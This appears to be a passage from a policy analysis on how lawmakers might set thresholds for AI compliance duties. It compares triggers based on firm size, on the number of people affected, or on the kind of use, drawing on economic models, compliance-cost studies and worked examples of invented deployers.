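Neither a headcount nor a count of users would have brought the Almendralejo app under any duty, but lawmakers who want a threshold still have to choose what to measure. There are serious arguments for measuring the firm, for measuring the people it reaches and for having no threshold. Each rests on a few premises that can be tested against the cases.

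### The argument for sparing small firms

The argument for a size trigger goes like this:

1. Part of the cost of complying is fixed.
2. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small firm.
3. So the law should spare small firms.

Compliance costs usually have a fixed part. Bradford gives the example of a law against discrimination that makes firms rewrite their job descriptions. Rewriting one costs the same whether the firm hires ten administrative assistants a year or one every ten years. A jewellery company with 90 employees told a Senate committee that it had spent $4,000 on such rewriting and spent another $2,500 a year finding out what the regulations meant.

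Saying that an audit "weighs more heavily" on a small firm could mean that the firm is less able to pay or that the audit protects fewer people for the money. A $60,000 audit uses the same resources at a small firm as at a large one. Bradford's break-even formula concerns the money spent per person protected, so its N should be the number of people the rule protects.

In labour law, a firm's headcount is nearly the same as the number of people affected. A French firm with 49 employees has 49 people whom a works council would represent. With AI, deployers mostly score people who are not their staff. Fixed costs are therefore a reason to spare firms that affect few people, and headcount is a good substitute for the number affected only when the staff are the people at risk.

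The remaining argument for exempting small firms is ability to pay, since a firm with six employees may not have $60,000. But headcount is a poor guide to wealth among software companies, and lawmakers can help poor firms without exempting them, as the EU does with its shorter documentation form. Bradford also denies that a rule is wrong merely because it would put small firms out of business. In his example, five firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that produces a benefit of 90 at each, so the rule costs more than it yields while they remain separate. If they merged at a cost of 50, complying would cost 350 and the benefit would be 450, which makes the rule worth applying.

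He adds that the relevant cost is that of a firm's cheapest response to the rule, which for a small employer may be to give up the AI tool. A shop with 12 applicants a year can read the applications in an afternoon, so covering it may cost society a few hours of the owner's time and any benefit the tool provided, which is much less than $60,000. This cost is often too small to justify an exemption, though the owner may be as biased as the tool.

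### What firms of different sizes spend

Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* reports a survey with a similar result for rules that are the same for every firm.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found instead that the share of wages firms spend on regulation-related tasks rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At the peak, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest firms still spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest. The researchers estimated these shares by rating how closely 19,636 work tasks relate to regulation and combining the ratings with a government survey of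 about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined the tasks.

The two patterns are compatible because Trebbi and colleagues measured what firms spend under rules with many exemptions, not what small firms would spend if the rules covered them. They attribute the rise in spending to lighter rules for small firms and the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can assign the work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in enforcement matter much.

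The study's measure leaves out one-off set-up costs and payments to outside lawyers and accountants. Surveys put outside advice at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but small firms probably rely on it more. Still, the study weakens the claim that the smallest firms currently bear the heaviest compliance burden. It also gives some support to the EU's decision to extend relief to firms with up to 749 employees, if European firms resemble American ones.

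### What an exemption does to firms

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, analysed tiering, meaning lighter rules for smaller firms. In their model, the government taxes a harmful activity, and both the firm and the agency bear costs when the tax is collected. Firms differ in size because some have better managers. When compliance costs per unit fall as firms grow, tiered rules can sometimes leave some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off.

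Kaplow points out that this model assumes the government can tell what type each firm is. In practice, a capable firm can shrink or split until it looks like a small one, as firms did in Finland and Japan. In Kaplow's own model, the regulator sees only how much each firm produces. Complying has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and it reduces but does not eliminate the harm from each unit. The most productive firms exceed the threshold and comply, a middle group limits its output to the threshold, and the rest would have produced less than the threshold anyway.

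Stopping at the threshold isn't always bad in this model. Suppose a lender that complies would score 1,000 applicants a year, with $30 of harm remaining for each, or $30,000 in total. To avoid the duty, it scores only 800. If an untested score does $36 of harm, the total falls to $28,800. If it does $60, the total rises to $48,000. (Kaplow's model leaves out that the 200 applicants may go to another lender, which would move some of the harm instead of removing it.)

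High compliance costs are a weak argument for raising a threshold. A lender that only just prefers to stop at 800 applicants, rather than serve 1,000 and take on the duty, saves about as much in compliance costs as it loses in profit on the other 200. The effect on society of letting that lender avoid the duty therefore depends only on the change in harm. Costs still matter indirectly, because they affect which firms are near this break-even point.

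Kaplow also shows that exempting no firms can be best, however expensive the rule. Bradford, by contrast, concludes that a rule with fixed costs always has some firm size below which it isn't worth applying, leaving aside the cost of running the exemption. Bradford's formula takes the firms as given, whereas in Kaplow's model an exemption also brings in firms that could not have survived under the rule. If each untested decision does more harm than good, those firms should not be making them. Such entry matters especially for AI, since a few people can rent a model and start scoring borrowers within weeks.

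### The argument for counting people

The argument for a reach trigger has a similar form:

1. Expected harm grows with the number of people a system affects.
2. Duties should match expected harm.
3. So the number of people affected should decide who owes the duties.

Expected harm is the number of people a service reaches, multiplied by the chance that any one of them is harmed and by how bad the harm is. Ranking services by number alone is accurate only if the chance and severity of harm are similar across them. These are fairly similar among water suppliers, and probably among hiring tools that do the same job, but very different between a suicide forum and a shopping site.

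Duties should also match the harm they would prevent, which can be much smaller than the harm a service does. Britain's strictest duties would probably have done little for the members of the suicide forum, even if those duties had applied to it.

A reach trigger also needs an honest count, which can be hard to get, as Spain's registers and Telegram's channels show. Applications are easier to count than users, so reach is most reliable for comparing systems of the same kind, particularly those that judge people.

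### The argument for no threshold

Someone wrongly refused a loan loses as much whether the lender has 20 employees or 20,000, and whether it refuses ten people or a million. If the law should protect people equally against equal harms, neither the lender's size nor its reach should affect its duties.

The claim about equal harm is nearly right. The exception is that being refused a loan does more harm when most lenders use the same tool, because the applicant has fewer places left to try. The same is true of shared hiring tools.

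The argument that everyone deserves equal protection, however many people a firm reaches, works better for duties owed to individuals than for tests that look for patterns across many people. A $60,000 test costs $5,000 per applicant for a lender with 12 applicants and 60 cents per applicant for a lender with 100,000. Few people would insist on testing the smaller lender if the money could protect many more borrowers elsewhere. But each applicant can claim the right to be told that a machine scored them, to learn why they were refused and to have a person look again, regardless of how many others the lender refused. Colorado's 2026 act applies such duties to firms of every size.

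### Four deployers on paper

The table applies both triggers to four invented deployers. The duty is a yearly test of the AI system, and its whole cost is treated as fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. The harm prevented per person is an average over everyone the system affects, most of whom the test would not help. The size trigger is 50 employees and the reach trigger is 50,000 people a year.

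| Deployer | Employees | People affected a year | Harm prevented per person | Harm prevented in total | Fixed cost | Size trigger covers it | Reach trigger covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer that scores job applicants | 10,000 | 40 | $2,500 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes | No |
| Online lender that scores borrowers | 45 | 100,000 | $30 | $3,000,000 | $60,000 | No | Yes |
| Letting agency that scores tenants | 6 | 300 | $500 | $150,000 | $60,000 | No | No |
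| Cinema chain that recommends films | 3,000 | 2,000,000 | $0.02 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |

The test is worth its cost for everyone except the cinema chain, which is the only deployer that both triggers cover. Adding up the harm prevented minus the cost gives the following results for different rules:

| Rule | Who owes the test | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 employees | Manufacturer, cinema chain | $20,000 |
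| At least 50,000 people | Lender, cinema chain | $2,920,000 |
| Either | Manufacturer, lender, cinema chain | $2,960,000 |
| Both | Cinema chain | −$20,000 |
| Any decision about jobs, loans or housing | Manufacturer, lender, letting agency | $3,070,000 |

These four examples were chosen because the triggers give different results for them, and the lender accounts for most of the totals. A real economy also has thousands of letting agencies that score 20 tenants a year. Testing at one of them would cost $60,000 and prevent $10,000 of harm, so a rule based only on use would need a minimum number of people affected.

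The right minimum number of people depends on how the system is used. With these figures, the test breaks even at 24 job applicants, 120 tenants, 2,000 borrowers or 3 million cinema customers. No single minimum could come close to fitting all four uses. Separate minimums for each kind of use might, but lawmakers would have to set them before anyone knew how much harm the tests prevent. A rough guess would often be enough, because the break-even points are so far apart.

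### The California report's tests

Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold for developers of general-purpose models. They illustrate each with a rule from another field:

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Example from another field | When the developer knows the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, revenue | Businesses with up to 10 employees needn't keep certain injury records | Before it builds anything |
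| Cost | Computing power, money | Factories that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Results on tests of ability or risk | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
| Impact | Number and kind of uses | The EU's 45 million users | After release |

The factory example is an odd fit, since tons of pollution are closer to harm than to cost.

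Even when a threshold matches the aim of the law, it also matters when a company can know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but checking computing power may require monitoring the developer's computers. Impact is hardest to check, especially for models that anyone can download, because even the developer may not know who uses them. New York's hiring law illustrates the risk of letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them.

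The report advises against generic developer thresholds "given the current AI landscape". This leaves room for AI-specific measures, such as the research spending threshold suggested by Ball and Ramakrishnan. California's lawmakers later combined a computing power threshold with a revenue test, which is consistent with the advice if the revenue test is meant to spare start-ups.

Bommasani and colleagues would use computing power only as an easily applied first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. The threshold has to be low, because developers that the filter misses won't be examined further. According to Kaplan, California's threshold of 10^26 calculations already misses some models that advanced the frontier.

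In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) also propose testing how closely a measure tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, whether a company can predict its status, and whether the measure will stay accurate. Headcount is predictable but easy to evade. Arnold and Bernardo also want lawmakers to schedule regular reviews of each threshold and to include a clause stating the law's purpose so that an agency can't stretch it to cover unrelated systems.

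### Combining triggers

California's privacy law uses an either-or rule, which covers a firm that exceeds any one of several thresholds. It applies to businesses with high revenue, and also to smaller ones that, for instance, buy, sell or share the personal data of 100,000 people or households. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed rules under this law on audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The agency estimated that 24,667 firms met the revenue test of $28 million and another 27,659 qualified only through the other tests, so a revenue test alone would have missed more than half of the covered firms.

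The agency estimated that reporting would cost a typical business $20,431 a year. That is 0.07% of revenue for a firm at the $28 million threshold, and 2% for a data broker with $1 million in revenue. An either-or rule is therefore good at finding firms that can do harm, but it does a poor job of sparing those with little money. Under the final rules, some of a covered business's duties then depend on how it uses data. It must assess the risks if it sells personal data or uses automated systems for significant decisions, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

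If a rule covers only firms above every threshold, a firm can escape it by staying below one. California's heavier frontier duties work this way, so they miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The same effect can be harder to spot in an exemption. A failed Colorado bill exempted any business below either of two limits, so it would have covered only businesses that reached both.

A law could also use both measures. The kind of use and the number of people affected would determine whether a duty exists, and the firm's size would determine how it complies, including which forms it files, how long it has to prepare and how large a fine it risks. The EU's AI Act does roughly this for high-risk systems, though without counting people. This arrangement still protects people judged by small firms, and it makes the jump in cost at the size threshold smaller because a firm that crosses it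 loses only the easier compliance terms.

Gradual duties further reduce the jump in cost at a threshold. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, studied two designs of a German electricity tax exemption. Exempted plants used more electricity under both, but the increase was larger where crossing the threshold lowered the cost of electricity they would have used anyway. An audit can't be done in part, so a gradual duty would vary how often it is required. If a $60,000 audit is due every third year above one threshold and every year above a higher one, the yearly cost is $20,000 above the first and $60,000 above the second, instead of going straight to $60,000. The disadvantage is that a faulty system may run for three years before anyone tests it.

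A more radical version, drawing on Kaplow's model, would charge firms for the harm they cause and let them choose whether to comply. If testing prevents $30 of harm per borrower, a lender could pay an extra $30 for each borrower it scores with an untested system. A lender with 1,000 borrowers would pay $30,000 and skip the $60,000 test, while one with 5,000 would choose the test over a $150,000 charge. This needs no threshold, but the government has to know the harm per person and trust the count of people affected. The EU's dispute over supervisory fees shows how contentious such a count becomes when money depends on every user.

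Averaging over several years protects firms that cross a threshold briefly, which is why France made its delay so long, but it suits AI services badly. A chatbot with 100,000 users in its first year, 1 million in its second and 10 million in its third has a three-year average of 3.7 million, so it would still fall below a threshold of 5 million. The Digital Services Act handles growth better because it uses a short period to decide when a service becomes covered and a longer one to decide when it stops being covered.

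It makes sense to add up companies with the same owner when judging whether a firm can pay, and to add up everyone who uses the same system, whoever owns them, when judging how much harm the system can do. The letting agency in the table would struggle to find $60,000, but if 200 agencies rent the same tool, a $60,000 duty on its vendor costs $300 per agency. Bradford notes that firms already get economies of scale by buying from outside specialists, such as sellers of standard pension plans. An agency that retrained the tool on its own records would still need its own test.

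Regulators could also exempt firms case by case. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has shown no contribution to a given risk after months in use, and the cinema chain could apply for an exemption on similar grounds. In *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues found in a theoretical model that such discretion can improve an inflexible rule, but the result assumes a fully informed and benevolent regulator. Case-by-case decisions also take staff time, and MetLife's 17-month review suggests they can take a lot when the firm resists.

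### Which duties need a threshold

The case for a threshold comes from fixed costs, and only some duties have large ones.

| Duty | What drives the cost | Does it need a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit, yearly impact assessment, compliance department | Mostly fixed | Yes, based on the people affected by the system, unless a vendor does the work once for everyone |
| Notice that a system is in use | A little to set up, then almost nothing | No |
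| Explanation of a refusal, chance to correct data | Number of people refused | Usually not |
| Review by a person | Number of appeals | Perhaps, if small firms pay much more per case |
| Report of a serious incident | Number of incidents | No |

A duty whose cost rises with each decision still has some fixed cost. Suppose an employer spends $1,000 setting up a process for explaining refusals and $15 on each letter, and each letter is worth $100 to the person who receives it. The benefits exceed the costs once the employer refuses 12 people. Exempting a shop that refuses five people would save society $575 ($1,075 in costs minus $500 in benefits). For that small gain, the regulator would have to police the exemption, and rejected applicants would have to find out whether it applied in their case.

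Bradford reaches no general conclusion about duties with no fixed cost. A bank with a trained team might review an appeal for $20, while a shop owner with no practice might spend $60 worth of her time. If a review is worth $40 on average, its benefit exceeds its cost at the bank but not at the shop. Colorado requires review only where it is "commercially reasonable", which suits a duty of this kind.

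In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about process, such as registering a model or reporting on its risks. They argue that a crude threshold does little damage in a process rule, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration and for the few companies that build frontier models. But their process rules also include independent risk assessments, and a similar rule that made every small employer pay for its own audit of the same hiring tool would do much more damage. The size of the fixed cost and the number of firms that pay it matter more than whether the rule concerns process.

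Cheap process duties could make expensive ones easier to enforce. A legislature that sets a threshold for audits could require every deployer below it to file a one-page statement of how many people it affects and how it arrived at the number. The statement would cost little, and an inspector could use it to check why a deployer had no audit. New York's hiring law gives inspectors no such explanation to check.
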